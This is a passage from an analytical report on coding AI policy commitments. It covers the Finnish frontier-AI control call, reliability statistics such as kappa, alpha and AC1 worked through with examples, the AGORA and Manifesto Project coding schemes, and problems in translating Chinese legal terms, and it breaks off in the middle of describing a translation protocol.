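1. **Discreteness.** It sets out a distinct action, a distinct goal or both.
2. **Precision.** Someone could identify and measure the result. "Prosperity" alone is too general, but "growth" passes because gross domestic product measures it.
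3. **Politically binding language.** The verb commits the leaders to act.
4. **Future orientation.** The sentence concerns what members will do, including a promise to continue something.
5. **"We-ness".** The members bind themselves, or an institution that they control.

The third test relies mostly on lists of verbs. "Pledge", "commit", "agree" and "promise" count. "Encourage", "promote", "support" and "should" count in some contexts. "Welcome", "urge" and "look forward to" don't count. "Call on" counts only if the members control whoever they are calling on.

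The discreteness rules determine how many commitments a sentence contains. When leaders pledged to import less energy through conservation and new energy sources, they made two commitments, since each action is measurable. If the pledge had said "or" instead of "and", it would count as one. A list after "including" doesn't normally split a sentence either, so a 2016 promise to tackle terrorist financing that named seven sources of money is a single commitment.

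Whether a statement counts as a commitment also depends on who makes it. "NATO should" is a commitment when the G7 writes it, because G7 members have great influence over the alliance. The same words from BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, would be advice to an alliance its members don't belong to.

Coders also use the verbs to grade how ambitious a commitment is. Promises to do more than before rate high, and promises to continue or reaffirm rate low. On this measure, the share of ambitious G7 commitments fell from 93 percent of 15 at the first summit in 1975 to 51 percent of 128 in 1996. Some of this fall would have happened even if new promises had stayed as bold as ever, because the first summit had no earlier commitments to reaffirm and by 1996 the group had two decades of them. Leaders may also have become more cautious. Sentences with two verbs add uncertainty.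 "We are committed to support" rates high if the coder goes by the first verb and probably low by the second, and the manual describes several ways to choose.

### One statement under two schemes

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026, is a good test because it is short and concerns the most capable AI. Even counting its supporters takes some care. The published list has 22 names, but one is the president of the European Commission and two are from Finland, which leaves 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Buza and Yönt Gökcen counted 20 governments and the EU in early October, and *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the total above 30 countries on 13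 October. The statement was open for further signatures, so the number could have grown. The figure of 21 might also come from counting Finland's two leaders separately. A tracker can avoid this confusion by listing each country with the date it signed. The list on 22 September didn't include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

The text opens with a few paragraphs on risk and then makes three calls. The table codes its main passages on the assumption that AGORA's screeners would accept a declaration with no legal effect and treat the three calls as operative text. Otherwise, the AGORA column would be empty.

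| Passage, in brief | AGORA | G7 tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control | No code, as part of the preamble | Not a commitment: nobody in particular has to act |
| The signatories welcome recent initiatives on frontier risks | No code | Not a commitment: "welcome" |
| Call 1: companies should develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Evaluation | Not a commitment: the signatories don't control the companies |
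| Call 2: governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share incident reports and widen access to trusted evaluation | Evaluation, probably also disclosure | Arguable; up to three commitments |
| Call 3: UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution | Probably convening and creating institutions | Doubtful; up to two weak commitments |

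The clearest disagreement is over testing, which is what made the news. AGORA's code applies because its definition requires only that the passage encourage evaluation. The passage fails the G7 tests because the leaders are telling someone else what to do. The manual makes an exception for texts that name a reward or penalty under the members' control, so the passage would probably have counted if the signatories had threatened to keep untested models off their markets.

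The G7 result is the better one for a tracker of government commitments, because no signatory promised to pass a testing law. The statement uses "mandatory" to describe tests within the companies' own safety protocols, and it does not specify who would make them mandatory. An entry reading "20 countries committed to mandatory AI testing" would record a demand on companies as a promise by governments.

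Call 2 is harder to code. The signatories are governments, so they control at least part of the group they are addressing, but the manual lists "All states should" among phrases that bind somebody else. It seems reasonable to count the call as a commitment by the countries that signed, since a government can hardly ask all governments to share incident reports and exempt itself. A coder who accepts this gets three commitments, on standards, transparency and access to expertise. A coder who also accepts Call 3 gets five, and a strict coder gets none. Readers can't tell from the total alone that this whole range comes from one question about the word "governments".

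Schwab and colleagues would record nothing at all, because they leave out non-binding multilateral initiatives.

Trackers can avoid much of this by splitting one label into separate fields for who is speaking, who has to act, what they must do, and which verb connects them. For Call 1, the entries would be governments, companies, test before release, and "call for". Users researching testing could then find the statement, and users looking only for promises could filter it out.

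### Codes built from one legal tradition

Many codes for AI policy start from the law their authors know best. Schwab and colleagues' framework draws on the EU's AI Act, the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process on advanced AI, and the OECD. They found that the EU, which is also in their sample, was the only jurisdiction with binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas they studied, and the only one whose definitions cover all six features in their account of general-purpose AI. They acknowledge that these results partly reflect the framework's origins.

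The advantage can extend to any country whose law resembles the EU's. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or a similar class, only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold and let officials designate particular models. The other fifteen rely on written descriptions, the kind of content a model produces, or both. If a codebook awarded a point for having a threshold, South Korea would gain it and those fifteen would not, even though a broad description might cover more models than a high threshold. As precautions, Schwab and colleagues set a lower bar than the EU does for what counts as a systemic risk, and they accepted definitions of generative AI on equal terms.

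AGORA has a similar problem with American law. Arnold and colleagues note that they all worked at US institutions and that this shaped the codes. They expected the codes to work for other countries' documents but had not fully tested that.

The usual reply, that comparison needs a common standard, is a good argument for having one scheme but doesn't justify taking it from a single statute. Arnold and colleagues argue that without standard concepts nobody can compare rules, add them up or follow trends. A separate codebook for each country would describe that country more faithfully but would make comparison impossible.

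Defining codes by what a rule achieves removes part of the bias. Suppose one country requires developers to test their models and send the results to a regulator, while another has the regulator's staff run the tests. A code for "developer must submit an evaluation" gives the first country a 1 and the second a 0, although people in both are about equally protected. The evaluation rule in Schwab and colleagues' study handles this correctly because it requires an identified actor to do the measuring without specifying which. Codes could also start from international principles. The OECD principles that Global Trade Alert used draw on more countries than any one law does, though mostly wealthy democracies wrote them.

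A team can also check how much its results depend on the coding scheme by coding the same texts under a different one. MIT's *AI Governance Map* did this for roughly 1,000 AGORA documents, using a language model to sort them by a second set of categories, including risk types, sectors and the actors affected. If a country ranks high under one scheme and low under another, the ranking depends heavily on the codes. Recoding can't correct for AGORA's tilt toward American documents, and MIT warns that the patterns in its map reflect the priorities of that material.

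## Testing whether coders agree

Coders can still have to guess how to apply a codebook that looks clear. The usual test is to have two coders label the same texts and compare their codes. The coders have to work independently, a condition that Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken include in their definition of reliability in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*. AGORA's ordinary workflow doesn't meet this condition, because the second annotator reviews tags that the first has already chosen. The review catches mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the first annotator's tag may accept it even when it is doubtful.

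Benoit's lecture slides on content analysis, *Day 3* (2011), rank the possible tests by strength. In the weakest, one coder labels the same text twice, which shows only whether that person is consistent. Comparing two coders shows whether somebody else could reproduce the codes. The strongest test compares coders' labels with a trusted standard coding, though its value depends on the quality of that standard.

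### One rare code on 100 documents

Suppose coders A and B read the same 100 policy documents and record whether each one requires developers to test a model before release. Few do, so both coders answer "no" most of the time.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **A: no** | 3 | 92 |

Raw agreement is the share of documents that both coders answered the same way, here 94 out of 100, or 0.94. It is this high even though A and B each marked five documents and had only two in common. If a tracker published A's list of laws that require testing, B would reject three of the five.

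The 92 documents that neither coder marked produce most of the agreement, and many of them were probably easy. Several statistics try to remove this easy agreement by estimating how often the coders would match by chance. All of those below have the same form:

score = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores differ only in how they estimate C.

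Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, calculates the agreement expected by chance, C, from each coder's own rate of "yes" answers. If A says "yes" to a share *a* of the documents and B to a share *b*, then C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Both shares are 0.05 here, so C = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, and kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha pools all 200 labels, ten of which are "yes". Two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ with probability 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or 0.0955. The coders differed on 6% of the documents, so alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955 = 0.37. With two coders, alpha is usually close to kappa. In Benoit's example, where the coders agree on six of ten articles, kappa is 0.091 and alpha is 0.095. Alpha's main advantage is that it also works with more than two coders, missing codes or ordered categories.

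The G index, which J. W. Holley and J. P. Guilford published in 1964, sets chance agreement, C, at 0.5 for every yes-or-no code, as if coders tossed coins. This makes G = 2P − 1, which is 0.88 here. G therefore gives the same information as raw agreement on a different scale.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. He reasoned that coders know the answer for most documents and guess only on the hard ones, so they can agree by luck only when at least one of them guesses. He estimated the share of guesses as 4m(1 − m), where *m* is the average of the two coders' "yes" rates. Half of the guesses should match, so C = 2m(1 − m). With *m* at 0.05, C is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.93.

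The last column of the next table shows what happens if B stops reading and answers "no" to everything, while A still marks five documents.

| Statistic | Question it answers | C | Score | Score if B always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the coders give the same answer? | none | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | Do they match more often than if each had handed out the same number of "yes" answers at random? | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
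| Alpha | Do they match more often than labels drawn from one shared pool? | 0.905 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| G | Do they match more often than two coin tosses? | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | How much agreement is left after removing lucky guesses on hard documents? | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Raw agreement, G and AC1 all rise when B stops reading and marks every commitment absent, so a tracker that judged its coders on these scores alone would rate a coder who never found a commitment higher than one who did.

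### The dispute over rare codes

The main complaint about kappa, as Hovy summarizes it in *How Item-Response Models Can Help us Take the Headache out of Annotation*, is that it overestimates chance agreement when one label is very common. A careful coder looking for a rare duty isn't giving five "yes" answers at random, so subtracting 0.905 for chance seems harsh. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online #Keep4o backlash, used AC1 as its main statistic for ten codes on 1,482 posts because several of the codes were rare.

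How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If two coders each judge 90 percent of documents correctly, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of documents however common the code is. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the documents deserve a "yes", but only 0.25 if 5 percent do. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, as the critics say, but the data are much worse in the second because about two-thirds of each coder's "yes" judgments are wrong. AC1 rises instead, from 0.64 to 0.76.

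Most tracker users want something like a list of countries that require testing. They should not ignore the fall in kappa, because the low score reflects how many entries are wrong. Kappa or alpha is therefore the better choice for rare safety provisions, although someone deciding whether to rehire the coders might reasonably ignore the fall. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls lenient statistics liberal and strict ones conservative. On the 100 documents above, AC1 is the liberal statistic and kappa the conservative one.

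*HebID* (2025), a study of social identities in Hebrew political texts, shows that codes with different raw agreement can have nearly the same kappa. Two of its authors coded 304 sentences. They agreed on 91.4 percent of sentences for the identity "Democrat" and 98.7 percent for "Ultra-Orthodox", but the kappas were 0.703 and 0.708. They disagreed about 26 sentences for "Democrat" and only four for "Ultra-Orthodox", but those four lower kappa a lot because the code is so rare. The figures imply that each coder used it for about seven sentences, five of them in common.

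This problem is common in political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recoded material from published political science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of labels were positive, the new coders' raw agreement was above 85 percent but alpha was below 0.45. The coders had no training, pilot round or discussion of disagreements, so a trained team would probably do better. Schwab and colleagues found only two testing provisions in binding law that apply to the company that built the model, so the codes of most interest for AI safety can be much rarer than 14 percent.

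### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers generally want a single threshold for acceptable coding, but several are in use. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known scale for kappa in 1977, though they called its divisions arbitrary. It labels scores of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher scores "almost perfect". Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, and traced both figures to a policy he and colleagues adopted for a study of television in the 1960s. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, put the usual threshold in most fields at roughly 70 to 80 percent.

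None of these figures is based on how much error a particular use can tolerate. A journalist counting countries with any AI strategy can tolerate more error than a ministry deciding whether foreign safety tests are equivalent to its own. Cut-offs also don't carry over from one statistic to another. On the Landis and Koch scale, the coders' agreement in the worked example is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

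Small samples make the cut-offs even less useful. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval for that kappa of 0.37 from about −0.03 to 0.77, so the true value could be close to zero or well into "substantial". The formula is unreliable with so few "yes" answers, but changing just one of B's decisions can also move kappa out of the "fair" range. If B had missed one of the two shared documents, kappa would have been 0.19, which is "slight". If B had caught one of A's other three, it would have been 0.52, which is "moderate".

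Coding more documents helps, but slowly, because a random sample would need about 1,000 documents to include 50 with a code that applies to 5 percent of them. Researchers can save effort by including more documents that are likely to have the code, but the resulting agreement score then applies only to the sample. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used this method with two language models as coders. The first had flagged 5.7 percent of all posts as strong claims about identity. Half the posts in the test sample came from this flagged group. The second coder confirmed 19 of these 50 posts and flagged none of the others. Kappa was 0.37, but according to the study, this doesn't estimate agreement across the whole collection.

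The true figure could be higher or lower. If the second coder would never add a post, kappa across the whole collection would be about 0.54. The second coder added none of the 47 unflagged posts that both coders labeled, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 6 percent. Unflagged posts make up most of the collection, so that rate would bring kappa down to about 0.27. A tracker that tests its coders on a sample rich in safety laws faces the same uncertainty, so it also needs to include a fair number of ordinary documents.

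### AGORA's reliability test

Arnold and colleagues tested AGORA's coding on 21 instruments of various types from several jurisdictions. For each instrument, two annotator-validator pairs with no member in common each decided which of the 77 codes applied. This design was sensible because it compared the pairs' finished work after internal discussion, which is the kind of data users download. A test of single annotators would probably have shown less agreement.

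In the published proceedings, Arnold and colleagues report an average G index of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1 across the codes, and an average AC1 of 0.83, ranging from 0.43 to 1. They conclude that agreement was variable but generally substantial.

At least one of these two sets of figures is mislabelled. With two categories, the chance term C in AC1 is 2m(1 − m), which is at most 0.5, while in G it is always 0.5. Both scores equal (P − C) / (1 − C), which falls as C rises, so AC1 is never lower than G for the same code. But the reported AC1 is lower than the reported G, both on average and for the worst code.

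The numbers fit if the values labelled "G" are raw agreement and those labelled "AC1" are G. Fifteen agreements on 21 instruments is 71.4 percent, which gives a G of 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43. These match the two reported minimums. The averages fit too, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83. Eighteen agreements out of 21 would also give a G of 0.714, but then no code could have an AC1 below 0.714, and the reported minimum is 0.43. The mixed scale, with 91.4 beside a maximum of 1, also suggests that somebody copied percentages into the wrong place.

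With the labels swapped, the pairs agreed on 91.4 percent of decisions and the average G was 0.83. The actual average AC1 isn't reported but must be at least 0.83. A G of 0.914 for AGORA is therefore too high, and an AC1 of 0.83 is probably too low. The error does little to weaken Arnold and colleagues' conclusion, since both statistics tend to be high for rare codes.

Rare codes are the bigger concern, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. The test compared two pairs' coding of 21 instruments on 77 codes, which makes 1,617 comparisons. The pairs agreed on 91.4 percent of these and disagreed on 139, or between six and seven per instrument. Instruments in AGORA had an average of 10.2 codes in May 2024. If the 21 test instruments were typical, the two pairs would have agreed on about seven codes per instrument, and each pair would have applied about three more that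 the other didn't. Roughly a third of an instrument's tags would then change if another pair did the work. Kappa calculated over all the decisions together would be about 0.63, which is respectable for a scheme with 77 codes but less reassuring than 91.4 percent agreement.

The figures for single codes are much less certain, because each rests on only 21 instruments. Agreement on 15 of 21 is compatible with true agreement from about 50 to 86 percent, and even agreement on all 21 is compatible with true agreement as low as about 85 percent. Perfect agreement may also mean only that neither pair ever used the code, which wouldn't show whether they would recognize it. The lowest score among 77 codes will be partly due to chance, so AGORA's staff would need a larger test before rewriting a definition. The test also predates AGORA's move to coding by segment, so it doesn't show how reliably annotators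 tag segments.

### Recoding party manifestos

The Manifesto Project had been publishing data for decades before outsiders tested its coding on a large scale. According to *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), the project had by then covered nearly 4,000 manifestos from almost 1,000 parties, and a single expert had coded each manifesto. Nobody could therefore calculate agreement between coders from the data alone.

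The project did test its coders during training, using a reliability test in its handbook, *Manifesto coding instructions* (Volkens, 2002). But according to Benoit's slides, the reliability coefficient in the published dataset is a correlation between the percentages a coder gave to each category in the training text and the percentages in a master coding. This is a weak check because it would have missed the problem in the worked example above, where A and B put the same share of documents in each category but disagreed on most of the documents that either of them marked.

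Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, therefore asked trained coders to code sample manifestos that the project supplied, then compared the results with one another and with the project's own "gold standard" codings. *Day 6* (Benoit 2012), another set of lecture slides, describes the test in more detail. The participants had all coded for the project. They worked online on text already divided into statements, so the test excluded any disagreement about where one statement ends and the next begins. Seventeen people coded a British text and twelve coded one from New Zealand.

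The conditions favored the project, since the coders were its own and the texts came from its coding instructions. Mikhaylov and colleagues still concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem. They also showed its effect on the project's most popular product, a left-right index that subtracts the percentage of left-wing statements from the percentage of right-wing ones. The effect can be large. In one reliability test reported in the slides, the master coding gave the text a score of 25.2, which places the party clearly on the right, while the median test coder gave it 5.96, which is near the center.

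A passage from a New Zealand National Party manifesto in the slides helps explain why trained people disagreed. The master coding puts a promise of full employment under "Economic Goals" but, two statements later, puts the party's refusal to accept unemployment as a tool of economic management under "Labour Groups: Positive". A coder could easily reverse these or put both in the same category. Benoit and colleagues blame the complexity of the 56-category scheme and the uncertain boundaries between categories.

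Mikhaylov and colleagues recommended a much simpler scheme. Benoit and colleagues later tried one, asking readers only whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then where it fell on a five-point scale. Across 18,263 sentences from British manifestos, many paid amateurs working online estimated party positions as well as experts did. But if an established project simplifies its scheme, its new codes won't be comparable with its old ones. AGORA has more codes than the Manifesto Project and a much shorter history, so simplifying would probably disrupt it less now than later.

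### High agreement and wrong totals

Researchers usually revise the codebook and retrain coders until agreement passes the threshold. They then resolve or average out the remaining disagreements and treat the codes as correct. Grimmer and colleagues do not object to the training or the statistics, but they argue that the remaining error is not safe to ignore unless agreement is nearly perfect.

Their argument starts from what researchers usually want, which is the share of documents in a category and not the code for any single document. Suppose a coder is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" documents. Then:

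coded share = accuracy × true share + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − true share)

A coder's errors cancel out in the total only if they wrongly add as many provisions as they miss. This happens when half the provisions belong in the category and the coder is equally accurate on both halves. When the category is rare, the coder has many more chances to add a provision wrongly than to miss one. If 20 of 1,000 provisions require developers to test, and a coder has a 96 percent chance of classifying each one correctly, the coder will find about 19 of the 20 and wrongly add about 39 of the other 980, for a total of 58. Two such coders working independently would agree on 92 percent of provisions, well above the usual threshold, but both would report nearly three times the correct number.

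Kappa for these coders would be only 0.30, so a team that required 0.8 would have noticed a problem. But no agreement statistic can detect errors that coders share, such as the misreading of Japan's purchasing guideline.

Grimmer and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two coders agree on a share *a* of documents, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + a) / 2, so agreement of 94 percent caps average accuracy at 97 percent. The agreement rate sets no minimum, because the coders might be wrong whenever they agree.

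To get further, researchers have to make an assumption about the coders. Grimmer and colleagues suggest an optimistic one, that coders are right whenever they agree and that at least one is right whenever they disagree. In the worked example, this means that between two and eight of the 100 documents truly require testing, although each coder reported five.

Two coders labeled 121 news stories from a study of how the American press covers income inequality. They agreed on 88 percent of the stories, and each found that about 12 percent were about inequality. Using the optimistic assumption and also assuming that accuracy was constant across categories, Grimmer and colleagues calculated a true share between 7 and 12 percent. Allowing for the small sample widened the range to between 0 and 19 percent, so a level of agreement that would satisfy most journals still left the share of inequality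 stories very uncertain.

The method assumes constant accuracy, meaning that coders are as good at recognizing a testing duty as they are at recognizing its absence. This is doubtful for rare and technical provisions in policy texts. In simulations where the researchers dropped the assumption, the calculated range contained the true share only 65 percent of the time. Teams with the resources to code a reference sample carefully can measure each kind of error directly and correct their totals.

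Some scholars would deny that a disputed document has one correct code. Grimmer and colleagues answer that their range is still meaningful, because it then covers the results of applying different mixtures of the two coders' interpretations. This reading may be more natural for AI policy. Whether a government commits itself when it calls on "governments" to share incident reports is a question of interpretation that more coder training won't settle. A tracker could mark such provisions as contested and publish totals with and without them.

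### What researchers publish

Readers can't judge any of this unless researchers report it, and political scientists often don't. Between 2010 and 2024, seven journals of American political science associations published 258 articles that mentioned human coders, and 150 of those used human coding to create data for their own analysis. Of the 150, 30 percent gave no measure of reliability, 37 percent described their coders inadequately and 41 percent described the procedure in too little detail for anyone to repeat it. Only 29 percent met all three standards, though newer articles did somewhat better. Most reported scores were high, but one was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41.

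Trackers could avoid most of these problems by publishing four counts for each code: the number of documents marked by both coders, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The counts should be taken before the coders discuss their disagreements or, where pairs do the coding, before the two pairs compare results. Readers could then calculate every statistic in this section and see whether a perfect score came from 20 shared findings or from none. For AGORA, the counts would fit in a table with 77 rows, which would have shown which figures had the wrong labels.

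## Comparing across languages and country experts

A team can agree well on documents in one language and still get comparisons between countries wrong. A tracker may show a false difference between two countries because it holds fewer texts from one, a word changed meaning in translation, or the countries' coders had different ideas of what counts as "strong". An agreement test on English documents detects none of these errors.

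### Missing languages

Collections of AI policy are overwhelmingly in English. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,233 AI policy instruments, of which 1,162, or 94 percent, have English source text. The other 71 are in twenty languages. The English share partly reflects where the team found its texts, because a Chinese instrument taken from an English publication counts as English. Of the 23 instruments held in Chinese, two have a published translation, eleven have a machine translation and ten have no English text. Searching only the English text misses those ten and makes China look less active than it is.

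A researcher who leaves out some languages can still calculate how much the omission could change the results. Faveri and Bhasin warn that the non-English strategies they left out may contain goals or principles they missed. They found human rights among the goals of 23 of the 74 strategies they coded, or 31 percent. By one of their two counts, they excluded 11 strategies. If none of the 11 has a human rights goal, the share falls to 27 percent, and if all of them do, it rises to 40 percent. With their other count, of 20 exclusions, the range is 24 to 46 percent. Support for national AI research, which they found in 71 strategies, would be at least 76 percent even with 20 exclusions, so it would still be more common than human rights, although the human rights share is quite uncertain.

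Regional comparisons are less reliable, because languages cluster by region. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that African governments follow the African Union's strategy more closely than EU members follow the EU's. Every national strategy they coded is in English, so this finding applies only to African governments that publish in English. Those that publish only in French, Arabic or Portuguese may follow the African Union's strategy more closely, or hardly at all.

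Translations also arrive late. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates many Chinese AI policies, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* gives the Chinese release date and the translation date for each text. One technical document on generative AI appeared in English five weeks after its release in Chinese, while a set of guidelines on AI standards took fifteen months. China's national standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, but the English text in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is dated 28 May 2026. For almost seven months, a tracker that relied on CSET would have had a draft and an earlier technical document but not the standard in effect.

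### One Chinese word for safety and security

The title of that standard contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' own English title uses "security". CSET translated the word as "safety" in most of the text, reasoning that the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* follows the official title and calls the 31 listed risks "security risks", while noting that some are closer to safety. A keyword search for "AI safety" could therefore find one English account of the standard and miss the other.

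Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), separates safety from security using a distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that its surroundings do to the system. A car whose cameras misjudge distance in fog has a safety problem even if every part works as designed. If an attacker remotely alters the car's software, that is a security problem, though it may well cause a crash.

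The Chinese standard contains both kinds of rule. Service providers must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of the 31 risks. They must also inspect models regularly for hidden backdoors and audit the underlying code for vulnerabilities, and CSET's translation switches to "security" for these rules. A coder who works from the title would put the whole document in one category, depending on the translator's choice of word.

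Translation can also hide a real change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more prominence to national security and crime. Xingyu Zhao uses the renaming to show that the two words mean different things in English. A Chinese tracker that used *anquan* for both would record no change. He proposes that engineers translate "security" as *anbao* (安保) from now on, but he would keep the names of existing laws and standards, so trackers will face the ambiguity for a long time.

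Choosing the better English word doesn't settle whether the standard is a safety commitment. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize society. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Coders should therefore keep the original word in the record and code each provision by the harm it addresses. A duty to find backdoors and a duty to filter political content would then get different codes, even though Chinese drafters can use *anquan* for both.

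### "Shall", "should" and "encourage"

Verbs matter even more than nouns because coders use them to decide whether a provision is binding. In English legal texts, "shall" usually imposes a duty and "should" usually gives advice. *英语法律文本中主要情态动词的作用及其翻译* (Li, 2007), a study of how to translate English legal modal verbs into Chinese, finds that "shall" is both the most common and the most disputed. English-speaking lawyers don't fully agree about it either, and Law.asia's *'Shall' or 'Must'* discusses whether "must" is just its modern form.

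The usual English renderings of some Chinese terms are a poor guide to their force:

| Original term | Where it appears | English renderings | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *yingdang* (应当) | Chinese statutes | "shall", "should", "ought to" | Usually sets a duty |
| *ying* (应) | Chinese technical standards | "shall", "must" | States a requirement |
| *yi* (宜) | Chinese technical standards | "should" | Makes a recommendation |
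| *ying* (應) | Taiwanese statutes | "shall", "must" | Leaves no choice |
| *de* (得) | Taiwanese statutes | "may" | Gives permission |
| *guli* (鼓励) | Chinese laws and policies | "encourage" | Sets no duty for those encouraged |

The first row carries the greatest risk of miscoding. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The State and Societal Obligations for the Rights of Preschool Children*, count 99 uses of *yingdang* in China's Preschool Education Law and find that most of them set duties, some strong and some weak. Yet the English title of their article translates the word as "ought to". *Should Refer to*, an article on how Chinese judges must treat guiding cases, translates it as "should" while explaining that it marks the judge's obligation. An English-speaking coder who reads "should" as advice, as is usual, would record a legal duty as a recommendation. Translating the word as "shall" would fix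 only part of the problem, because it would still hide the difference between the stronger and weaker duties that Chen and Zhang describe.

The Taiwanese permission verb, 得, can cause the opposite error. Yang (楊, 2024) explains in *法條中出現「應」與「得」，意思一樣嗎*, a guide to Taiwanese statutes for lay readers, that 得 pronounced *de* means someone may choose whether to act. In everyday Mandarin, the same character pronounced *dei* means "have to". A translator who doesn't know the legal usage could turn a regulator's power to inspect into a duty to inspect.

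One sentence of China's generative AI standard contains both a requirement and a recommendation. In CSET's translation, the rules for people who label safety data "shall" direct them to the main risks and "should" cover all 31. A translation that used "must" for both would turn the recommendation into a requirement. The code "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as a recommended national standard, so even its "shall" does not make it binding law by itself. A dataset of commitments therefore needs separate fields for the strength of the verb and the legal force of the document.

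Coders need a rule for identifying who must do what when a law uses "encourage". A law providing that the state shall encourage companies to test their models imposes a duty only on the state. A coder who looks only at "shall" and "test" could record a testing duty for companies. The fields described earlier for who must act and which verb applies would prevent this error if the coder fills them in from the original-language text.

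### What to translate

Researchers can have coders read each text in its original language, translate every text into a common language, or translate the codebook for coders who work in their own languages.

The Manifesto Project's coders read manifestos in their original languages. Volkens explains that coders in many countries follow common instructions, and that the project extended its coding scheme as it added countries. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026) uses the project's results to test language models on 513 manifestos from 48 countries in 32 languages, all coded by people from the original text. Coding the originals avoids translation errors but requires trained coders for every language, few of whom can check work in other languages.

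Translating the texts lets one team code everything, but it loses some information. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o predicted from speeches in the European Parliament whether the speaker voted for or against a proposal. It was right 84.2 percent of the time with speeches in their original languages, and between 75.8 and 78.1 percent of the time with translations by three different systems.

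Some of this loss may come from removing clues to the speaker's country rather than from changing the meaning. The test withheld the speakers' gender and political group, but a speech in Hungarian still shows that the speaker probably comes from Hungary, which helps predict the vote. Translation removes that clue. Predicting votes is also a different task from coding legal duties, and today's translation systems are much better than the ones in the test. The result is a reason to measure translation loss in a tracker, but the size of the loss in this test can't be applied to one.

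Human translation changes texts too. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) counted positive, negative and subjective words in Russian transcripts of political summits and in their English translations, and found significant differences. A professional translator had checked that the word lists matched. Counting words is a crude way to measure tone, since a good translation may express the same attitude in different words, but trackers that sort texts by keywords have the same weakness.

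An error in translating a codebook entry affects every text coded in that language, not just one. If the Spanish entry for "testing" used a word that also covers paperwork reviews, Spanish-speaking countries would all appear to require more testing than they do, and the pattern would look like a regional tradition. V-Dem, the democracy project, translates its questions and instructions into French, Russian and Spanish, but about 81 percent of its experts use the English version. It dropped Arabic because hardly anyone used it.

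Another option is to apply an English codebook to the original texts without translating them. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested this by having language models code party manifestos. When a reasoning model coded the topic of each statement, its Krippendorff's alpha against the earlier human coding was between 0.73 and 0.75 across three political systems, slightly better than the human crowd's benchmark. The languages of the three systems share a root, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in Arabic or Korean.

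AI laws are probably best coded by people who read the original text, using a single English codebook that lists the important original terms under each entry. Under the entry for a duty, coders would treat *yingdang* as binding unless the context weakens it. Second coders could still use translations to check the reasoning.

Studies that average over languages can't show which method works best. Crowd workers coded 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies in six language versions, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) uses the average of the six scores as its benchmark for language models. Averaging is sensible for locating a speech on a scale, but separate scores would be more useful for a tracker, since a version that consistently scored higher would reveal a problem with the language.

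### The protocol for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean

Schwab and colleagues chose their jurisdictions partly for the languages that their five researchers could read, but nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough. For instruments in these languages, they used a separate protocol:

1. A language model translated the text into English.
2. A second model translated the English back into the original language. The two models were Claude Opus, from Anthropic, and one from the French company Mistral.
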